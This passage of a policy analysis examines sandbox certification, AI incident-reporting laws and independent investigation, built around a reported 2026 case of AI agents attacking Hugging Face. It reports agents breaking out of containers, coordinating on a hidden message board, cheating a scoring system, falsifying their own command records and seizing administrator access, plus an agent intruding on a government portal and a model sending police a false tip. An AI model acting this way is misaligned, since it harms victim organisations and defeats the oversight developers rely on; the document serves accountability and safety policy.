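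The three-month limit is a judgement. A year seems too long, because UK AISI reported that a model had succeeded on "Cooling Tower" a month after reporting that an earlier version had failed. The list of changes matters more than the date, because an operator can rebuild a server the day after an inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Software could apply this rule to a sandbox by comparing the sandbox's settings with the certified ones before each run and blocking the run if they differ. The assessor would also have to verify that an agent can't alter this check.

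Withdrawing a certificate has to cover past tests as well as future ones. SC Media suggests asking evaluators whether they could tell, three months later, which customers' runs had used a faulty setup. A public register could list the affected builds and dates, so that readers of an old evaluation could see whether its certificate had been withdrawn. A breach in one environment should also suspend the certificates of others that share the faulty component until an assessor has checked those environments.

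### The case against certificates

Certificates could make people careless about monitoring. A board that wants to approve a dangerous test might stop asking about it once the developer shows a certificate. OpenAI concluded after the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. TechRadar describes a sensible order of defences at American nuclear plants, where automatic controls act first, operators on site come next, and a central body mainly audits both. Certification should be part of the audit, and an environment should qualify only if it has both automatic controls and a capable operator.

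Outsiders currently have even less information. When TechRadar's contributor tried to score OpenAI's failed sandbox from the company's disclosures, he found that OpenAI had called it "highly isolated" but had not named a mechanism or described its limits on files or computing resources. A narrow certificate would have made those gaps visible.

Standards bodies are slow, and a detailed rulebook for today's sandboxes could be obsolete before anyone adopts it. The standard could instead stay short and stable, requiring that no agent of the stated strength reach a system outside the boundary, while assessors update their test attacks as models improve. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for making policy in repeated rounds, starting with safeguards on which there is consensus. That approach suits containment as long as certificates issued under an old set of attacks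 expire quickly. A company that has recently had a major breach would have valuable experience to contribute, but it shouldn't write the first round of policy alone.

Keeping assessors independent will be harder. Fees create the same conflict here as in model evaluation, and few organisations have the necessary skills. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an opinion piece by the chief technology officer of the IT company Advania UK, describes a small, overstretched group of evaluators. If the firms that build sandboxes also certify them, they will be approving their own work or that of their few competitors. ARI's plan to begin with government examiners avoids some of this, but a government would have to hire people whom the developers also want. A rule that nobody may certify an environment they built or operate could take effect immediately.

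The cost could burden small evaluators most. At a hypothetical $20 a run, 30,000 runs would cost $600,000, as much as the top estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. Making the scheme voluntary may not protect them. Inc. Russia notes that customers could make even advisory findings a condition of purchase, raising costs and delaying projects, especially for small companies. Russia's Big Data Association, an industry group, considers the separate concept unnecessary.

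The requirements can vary with the danger of the test. A small evaluator that tests a weak model on a disconnected machine could publish its own checklist, while tests of advanced hacking by a model with its refusals removed would need a full certificate. Small evaluators could also rent time in a shared environment that an assessor has certified, which would cut the cost per test. But one fault in a shared environment could affect many evaluators, so it should meet a higher standard than a private one.

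## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

An authority can suspend a certificate or warn other users of a faulty component only if it hears about the breach. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later added that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

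### Which events count

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for an event that a developer must report. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
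- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

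These thresholds are high. If an agent took over a hospital's network and staff restored it before any patient was harmed, the developer would probably have nothing to report unless the agent had also deceived the developer. Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody has yet been hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this clause when it describes the law as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise.

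The deception clause has a narrow exception for tests. It excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceives its developer's monitors during a test designed to elicit hacking, the clause may still apply.

Legislators in California and New York considered broader rules. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, uses a definition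 close to California's.

### The AI reporting rules compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a legal commentary from IRMI, sets out the Act's reporting duties. CalMatters describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to the California law, but similar laws can set different deadlines. California and New York have similar definitions, yet California allows 15 days to report and New York allows 72 hours. A developer should therefore take the Illinois deadline only from the statute.

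Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for companies that sign it. The European and federal cyber deadlines given here come from the original texts, dated 2022 to 2025, so a compliance team should check for later amendments.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
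| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's definition | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
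| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, according to CalMatters | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
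| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 | Through the Act |

The 24-hour rule in California and New York applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it may not cover a model that is about to hurt someone for the first time.

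The required contents also differ. A California report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the developer to name the victim, explain the cause or describe a fix. A report under the EU Code should include all three, along with the chain of events and the model involved. A developer can send the cause later, but a California official who wants it has to ask for it.

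California and New York may each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. A developer that chose this route would have to send New York a copy of each report when it filed the report federally. California's law has no such condition, so the state could approve a federal rule under which it never received the reports.

### When the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but the law doesn't define that word. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' chief lawyers to define it themselves. A company could decide that it has discovered an incident when an engineer sees an alert, when the security team confirms it, or when lawyers conclude that it meets the legal test, and these moments may be weeks apart.

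New York's rule leaves less room for delay because its 72 hours can start when the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even without a formal finding. The EU Code's deadline runs from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, which suits a case like Hugging Face, where the victim knew about the attack days before the developer knew its own agents were responsible.

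These deadlines start only once the developer notices an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can meet them all. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*. The newsletter describes a two-month gap, but only nine days of it came after the discovery. A regulator should therefore ask for the dates of the event, the discovery and the report, and look for patterns in the delays before and after discovery.

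### An early warning, then a fuller report

Cybersecurity law has a longer history of dealing with the conflict between speed and accuracy. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, divides the report into stages:

1. **Within 24 hours** of becoming aware of a significant incident, the organisation sends an early warning. It states whether the cause may be malicious and whether other countries could be affected.
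2. **Within 72 hours**, it sends a notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact.
3. **Within a month of that notification**, it sends a final report on the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires covered organisations to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. They must then send updates when they learn something important. These duties start only when the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, puts a final rule into effect, and CISA had postponed that rule until at least May 2026.

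The EU Code also requires reports in stages. After the first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York let a developer amend its first report but don't require a second one.

A first report can be useful even when part of it is wrong. OpenAI called the findings it published on 21 July preliminary. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the company as saying it was sharing them to help defenders understand what had happened. Early accounts said the agents were trying to get the test's answers, but outside investigators later found that this was not their main aim.

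The mistake about motive did little harm. OpenAI's quick disclosure did a lot of good because it prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests within two days. If OpenAI had instead sent California a confidential report on the fifteenth day, 4 August, Anthropic might never have learned of it.

Reporting too quickly also has risks, because a warning that blames the wrong developer could damage an innocent company and send investigators after the wrong evidence. The first report should therefore separate what the developer knows from what it suspects, and leave out the cause if nobody knows it yet. SB 53 already allows for some honest mistakes, since its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

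An early warning about an AI incident could be very short. It would cover which outside systems the model had reached, whether it still had access, what credentials or data it had taken, and who was in charge of the response. OpenAI could have answered most of these questions on 20 July.

### The Hugging Face case under each rule

Suppose that OpenAI became aware on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

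| Rule | Would the attack count? | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | State officials said no; the deception clause is arguable | 4 August, or 21 July for imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force; later, the same doubt as in California | 23 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
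| NIS2 | Probably not for OpenAI; possibly for Hugging Face | 21 July for the warning, 23 July for the notification, 23 August for the final report |
| CIRCIA | Only with a final rule in effect and a covered company | 23 July |

**California.** Only the deception clause might apply, because nobody died or suffered a known injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents used a hidden message board, and some altered the record of the commands they had run. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for evaluations arguably doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A swarm of several hundred agents knowingly attacked a real company, which is some evidence that it did. But the alterations were always small-scale, and OpenAI says they did not affect the logs its monitors used.

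Snow gave the state's view more than two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings about the altered records. His conclusion may still be right, but the state should have reconsidered the question once it had that evidence.

**Europe.** OpenAI has signed the Code. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities but gives no date, so it is unclear whether the company met the five-day deadline.

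There is also some doubt whether OpenAI had to notify anyone in the EU. The Act's list of serious harms doesn't mention hacking as such, so a lawyer could argue that stolen code and compromised machines fall short of "serious harm to property". The Act also excludes research, testing and development work on models not yet on the market. The research model that did most of the damage was unreleased, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, had already been released. A rule that covered only released models would treat two agents in the same attack differently.

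The cyber laws NIS2 and CIRCIA put the main duty to report on the organisation whose own services suffer the incident. If they applied here, the report would come from Hugging Face, which had detected the attack by 16 July. Its reporting period would have started at least four days before OpenAI's. These laws are a good source of deadlines and reporting stages, but they can't replace a duty on the developer, which has the model, the prompts and the logs.

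### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. AI Central reports that the agent opened non-public files and that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, which puts the notice on 10 September.

OpenAI reportedly discovered the intrusion in August. If so, the intrusion went undetected for 44 to 74 days, and OpenAI then said nothing about it for another 10 to 40 days. A notice on 10 September would meet a 15-day limit only if OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August. It would miss a five-day or 72-hour limit for any discovery date in August.

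These limits are only a point of comparison, because it isn't clear that any of the AI reporting laws applied to the incident. California's definition would probably exclude it because nobody was hurt.

Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments or the victim. The reporting sections in California and New York also don't require a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into. This seems a more serious gap than the 15-day limit, because the victim can't start changing passwords, checking for stolen files and fixing the vulnerability until someone tells it about the break-in.

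OpenAI may have needed some of the time to confirm what its agent had done. That would justify sending a provisional warning and correcting it later, but hardly leaving a government uninformed for weeks when its system might still have been vulnerable.

### Near misses and internal use

In a September 2026 GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Without them, a victim may not know whom to contact, and a developer can honestly say it didn't know its model was involved.

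The best argument for requiring reports of near misses comes from OpenAI's own records. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal package server. No outsider was known to have been harmed, so this was at most a near miss. A 72-hour rule covering near misses would have required OpenAI to report it by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and explain why testing had resumed on 7 July, even if no official had read the report in time or known what to do with it.

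California's law already covers internal models in principle, since a report must indicate whether the incident involved internal use, but the harm requirement excludes most internal incidents. Extending the law to internal use would therefore change little unless legislators also lowered that requirement.

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports, depending on how it defines a reportable incident. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the models with published rates tried to cheat in about 8% to 14% of runs. If a developer performed 10,000 such runs a day and had to report every attempt, it would file between 780 and 1,410 reports daily. If each report took two hours to read, the authorities would need at least 195 officials working full time.

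Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs a day would produce about three reports a week, which one official could read in a day. A duty to report any unauthorised access by a model would produce somewhat more, because it would include internal systems like OpenAI's package server, but the number would still be manageable.

This definition also avoids a dispute over the term "loss of control". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to describing the Hugging Face attack as a "loss of human control". She argues that such terms obscure the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward on a task that people gave the model. A developer could use the same argument to avoid a law that covers only "loss of control". It is much easier to establish whether a model got into a system without permission. The "control incident"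 that three US agencies defined in October comes close to this definition, but the agencies' practices are voluntary.

Raw counts of incident reports can make careful developers look dangerous, because a developer that monitors its agents well will find more incidents. Suppose one company has 50 near misses and detects 80% of them, while another has 100 and detects 20%. The first files 40 reports and the second files 20, so the more dangerous company looks twice as safe. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking how many runs each company monitored and how it found each incident. They should also avoid publishing rankings based on raw counts. The next section discusses whether early reporting should protect a company from penalties.

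A good report of a near miss may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, so a government database of such reports would attract hackers. California must protect reports about internal use of models from unauthorised access and limit them to staff who need them. A developer could also send the technical details separately, once the flaw is fixed.

Large developers could report smaller near misses in the summaries of internal-use risk that they already have to send to California. These are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. New York has a similar requirement, but its regulator has to agree to any different schedule. The summaries are due whether or not an incident has happened, so officials could learn about a weakness before it causes one. At present they cover the developer's own risk assessments and don't have to list what went wrong. Adding a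 count of near misses, with a paragraph on each serious one, would be a modest change.

### What silence costs

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. New York's law has the same gap. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without facing these fines.

Outsiders can also struggle to tell which companies the law covers, because the definition depends on computing power that companies often don't disclose. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law in January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one.

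For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million. But the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, after the five-day deadline for Hugging Face had passed. A lawsuit, an investigation or a loss of customers may worry a large company more than California's fine. But those risks can also give it a reason not to report an incident if it thinks nobody will find out.

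The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would add a federal duty to report certain AI incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the model, report qualifying incidents, and preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

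That penalty is for defying an order, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to a company that failed to report. The newsletter's summary gives no reporting deadline. It also doesn't explain what makes an incident "qualifying", so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident would have counted. The coverage test is an odd fit for incident reporting because an unreleased research model, like the one in the July attack, earns no revenue.

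California may act sooner than Congress. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". In November, they recommended widening reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A 48-hour deadline would have required a report on the Hugging Face incident by 22 July. The recommendations are not binding and need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

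The wider definition is much more important than the 48-hour limit. Under the present definition, a developer that agreed with Snow would have had nothing to report, even with that limit.

### What authorities have received and published

The public can see very little of this reporting. California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from their public records laws. Each state will instead publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

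Nobody outside the Office of Emergency Services seems to know how many reports it has received. Early in 2026 it had no official reporting system, only contact details on its website. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports wouldn't prove a breach, because few events meet the definition. In Europe, OpenAI's notification is known, but there appears to be no public count of the incident reports sent to the AI Office.

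California's attorney general has learned more by investigating. CBS News reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident and others. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had notified affected organisations and published its findings. These inquiries led to the state's complaint in November, which gave a figure of more than 80 incidents.

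The people who receive reports will also have to decide which ones need attention first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this triage among the design choices that California still has to make. A short, standard form would help, with separate fields for the harm so far, the access the model gained and whether the danger continues. Officials could then deal with a report of an agent that is still inside somebody's network before a report of one that left months ago.

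There is a similar choice about what to publish. Anonymised totals protect trade secrets, but they wouldn't have given Anthropic a reason to check its test environments in July. For that, an authority would have to issue prompt technical warnings that describe the fault, without the developer's name if necessary. Neither state law requires such warnings. If the Office of Emergency Services keeps to the view it gave in August, its first annual report could leave out the Hugging Face attack and still be complete and accurate.

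## Investigating an incident and sharing the lessons

An incident report gives officials a date, a victim and perhaps a suspected cause. It rarely explains why an agent misbehaved or whether the developer's fix will work. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation, even when a developer has reported an incident. Outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI invited them.

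An investigator has to secure the evidence, establish which model acted and under what conditions, and find the cause. The remedy then needs testing, the findings need publishing, and someone has to check later that the developer made the changes.

### Keeping the evidence

Servers overwrite old logs, engineers rebuild faulty environments, and an agent may delete records itself. A developer that suspects an incident should stop automatic deletion and copy the records before it starts repairs. It needs to keep:

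- transcripts, with the chain of thought and the exact time of each action;
- configurations, including prompts, tools, network rules and the scoring code;
- model versions, including checkpoints from training, so that investigators can run the model again and look for when a habit began;
- network logs from the sandbox, its package server and the outer boundary, which can show what left even if a transcript is false;
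- alerts and staff decisions, which show what people knew and when they could have stopped the run.

Storage limits don't justify deleting transcripts. If 1,300 transcripts average 2 million tokens each, at about four characters a token, they take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Trade secrets and personal data are better reasons for caution, and they justify restricting access to the transcripts. GovAI wants the law to specify what developers must preserve.

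The copies also need protection from AI agents and theft. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Attackers also target investigators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

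Customers of testing firms need a right to see evidence they don't hold. Suppose a firm tests a model in April and discovers in July, during another customer's test, that its machines had been connected to the internet. According to SC Media, most contracts require the firm to warn a customer only about that customer's own engagement. A better clause would require the firm to warn the customer whenever it finds a serious fault in any configuration or shared service that the customer's runs used. The notice would list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity and the evidence still missing.

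The customer should also be able to ask the firm to check its old runs for a newly discovered fault. Otherwise, the firm has little reason to record which build each run used, and the logs may be gone by the time anyone asks.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July. It planned for two days on site, then invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

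Without the extra visits, Wijk and colleagues would have misidentified one of the agents' main organisers. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, which it had found by searching for the address of the agents' message board. Until then, Wijk and colleagues had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

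The investigators tested whether their final set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could use the same check, which is stronger evidence of completeness than a developer's assurance that it has handed over everything.

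The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

Their agreement set seven questions, which the table combines into six.

| Question | What they concluded | What stayed open |
| --- | --- | --- |
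| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | How OpenAI had trained the research model, which OpenAI partly redacted |
| What were their instructions? | To exploit one specified flaw, with other methods counting as failure | Whether training in teamwork led agents to treat each other's requests as orders |
| What happened, and in what order? | A timeline from the first message board to the end of the attack | Why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July |
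| How did they reason and collaborate? | They joined knowingly, to help other agents cheat | How training had produced that willingness |
| Did they hide their actions? | They altered records, apparently to fool the scorer | Whether some tampering was too subtle to find |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat | Whether OpenAI's hacking filters would have stopped them, though they would probably have blocked much of the attack |

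The researchers who built ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, while only 22% had never been solved by any model. Both figures can be right because "impossible" here means that the *specified* flaw can't be exploited, and an agent may have passed another way.

### Records the agents had falsified

Accident investigators normally assume that nobody has deliberately falsified the record, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts. They broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carries out commands. In one trial, the transcript shows a command to print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST".

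The investigators found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, always in small trials. The true number is probably higher, since their search missed at least one case they knew about. They argue that agents capable of erasing all traces would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and the investigators saw none.

That reasoning is less reassuring about the message board. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the machines that hosted it, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have altered it, because the agents had little reason to, but they can't rule it out.

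Records held by someone else offer a better check. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own systems. OpenAI's transcripts match Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off, but this confirms only the timing. Comparing individual commands would test much more, since a false entry in OpenAI's transcripts would have no counterpart in Hugging Face's log.

### A model that investigated its own copies

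At 2 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them. The investigators had six days, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The analysis agents made mistakes that took time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description to a private Hugging Face project. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first may have made the submission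 sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the analysis was "very credulous".

Sol might also have lied to protect other agents. The investigators noticed no such case but aren't confident they would have noticed one. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that they warned this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. They add that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI.

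A model from another developer, with no part in the incident, would be a safer choice for the analysis, though it might share some of the same weaknesses. People also need to read a random sample of the transcripts in which the model found nothing. If they read 50 of the roughly 1,200 transcripts with no reported falsification and found no falsification, up to about 6% of the transcripts, or around 70, could still contain some. Reading one transcript at a time also has limits. Greenblatt, quoted by Mother Jones, said he lacked good approaches for understanding what AI is doing and aiming at when many agents work together.

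### Was the investigation independent?

Critics object that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. The Indian Express complains that the company limited it to the week of the attack. The inquiry formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the takeover of more OpenAI systems after 13 July, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

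A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at LessWrong, an online forum, argued that the agents had planned the attack before the agreed period, and that the investigators should have asked for the earlier records and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. The dates don't support his claim about the planning, because the agents didn't set up the board they used for the attack until 8 July, which was within the period. His argument is stronger on the origins of the behaviour, because agents had already been building such boards for weeks.

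OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private report had over 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The later pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring has no such assurance.

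METR depends on good relations with developers. The investigators acknowledge that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The critics are right about the scope, which excluded some of the subjects most uncomfortable for OpenAI, such as how training produced the behaviour and whether the fixes would work. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but the investigators had no part in confirming it. The criticism is weaker when applied to the findings, because the investigators disputed OpenAI's account of the agents' motive, exposed the falsified records and listed what they could not establish.

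### Finding the root cause

METR published a more ambitious plan the day before its agreement with OpenAI. Under the plan, developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists two groups of questions to investigate. The first is about the behaviour itself: which models acted, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about where the behaviour came from: whether particular training runs rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and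 whether the planned fix addresses the cause.

To answer them, investigators would need to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and tools for searching the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough method is ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to provide basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, METR's investigators had the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but could not run the main model or search its training data.

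Reproducing the incident is also the fairest test of a remedy. Suppose investigators rebuild the July environment ten times, each with 100 agents and one message board, and an attack develops on eight boards. They apply the remedy, start ten new boards, and an attack develops on two. Luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. The sample size is 20 boards rather than 2,000 agents, because agents on the same board influence one another. Investigators should then try the remedy in a different kind of task, in case the developer has fixed only the July version of the problem. All of these tests need strong containment because a successful reproduction is itself an attack.

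### Two institutions from aviation

In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same hill after misreading the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential accounts of near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes.

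| | NTSB | ASRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose | Find the probable cause of accidents | Learn from errors and near misses |
| Who runs it | An independent federal agency | NASA, with money from the aviation regulator |
| How it gets evidence | Legal power to inspect, take evidence and issue subpoenas | Voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and others |
| Protection | Lawyers can't use the board's report in suits for damages, though factual records remain available | NASA removes names; the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations reported within ten days |
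| What follows | Public report and recommendations | Alerts, a newsletter and a searchable database |
| Main limit | Can't order anyone to make a change | Can't verify most reports or show how common a problem is |

Neither body punishes anyone. The regulator handed ASRS to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The NTSB relies on help from airlines and manufacturers, but it directs the investigation and writes the conclusions. An investigator can therefore use a company's expertise without accepting its terms.

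According to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, aviation owes much of its safety record to the systematic study of past accidents. AI lacks several of the conditions behind that record. No investigator has the NTSB's legal power to take evidence from an AI developer. Airliners carry protected flight recorders that meet a common standard, whereas each AI developer chooses its own logs, and some agents have learned to falsify them. AI incidents can also be harder to notice than a crash, and two of the victims in Anthropic's incident hadn't noticed the intrusion. Aircraft of the same type stay in service for decades, so a lesson about one applies to hundreds of others, but a frontier model may be obsolete before a long investigation ends. Lessons about test environments and training methods should stay useful for longer.

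Legislation could fix some differences. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a compulsory incident regime on the grounds that frontier AI is "security-critical", like aviation, civilian nuclear power and hazardous life-science research. But the proposed regime covers incidents after deployment, so it might miss an attack by an unreleased model during a test.

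### GovAI's proposals

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. This would address the weakness at OpenAI, which could have refused to let any investigators in. But few people are available to do the work. If three investigators spent three months on each of the 80 incidents that California alleges at OpenAI, the work would take 60 person-years. It might be sensible to require an investigation when an agent keeps attacking after recognising that a target is real, or when it falsifies records. The authority, rather than the developer, should choose the investigator and the scope.

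Victims and investigators often can't tell whose agent they are dealing with. *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report in The Insider, describes the agents behind the failed attack on the US Education Department's website as only "presumably" linked to OpenAI. Developers could add a signed identifier to their agents' web traffic, which would help when agents that are allowed online misuse the connection. It would do little about agents that escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through someone else's hacked sandbox, where nothing would have made them carry an identifier. For those cases, developers need searchable network logs and a contact who can compare them with a victim's evidence within a day or two. In July, OpenAI identified its own agents by matching stolen credentials.

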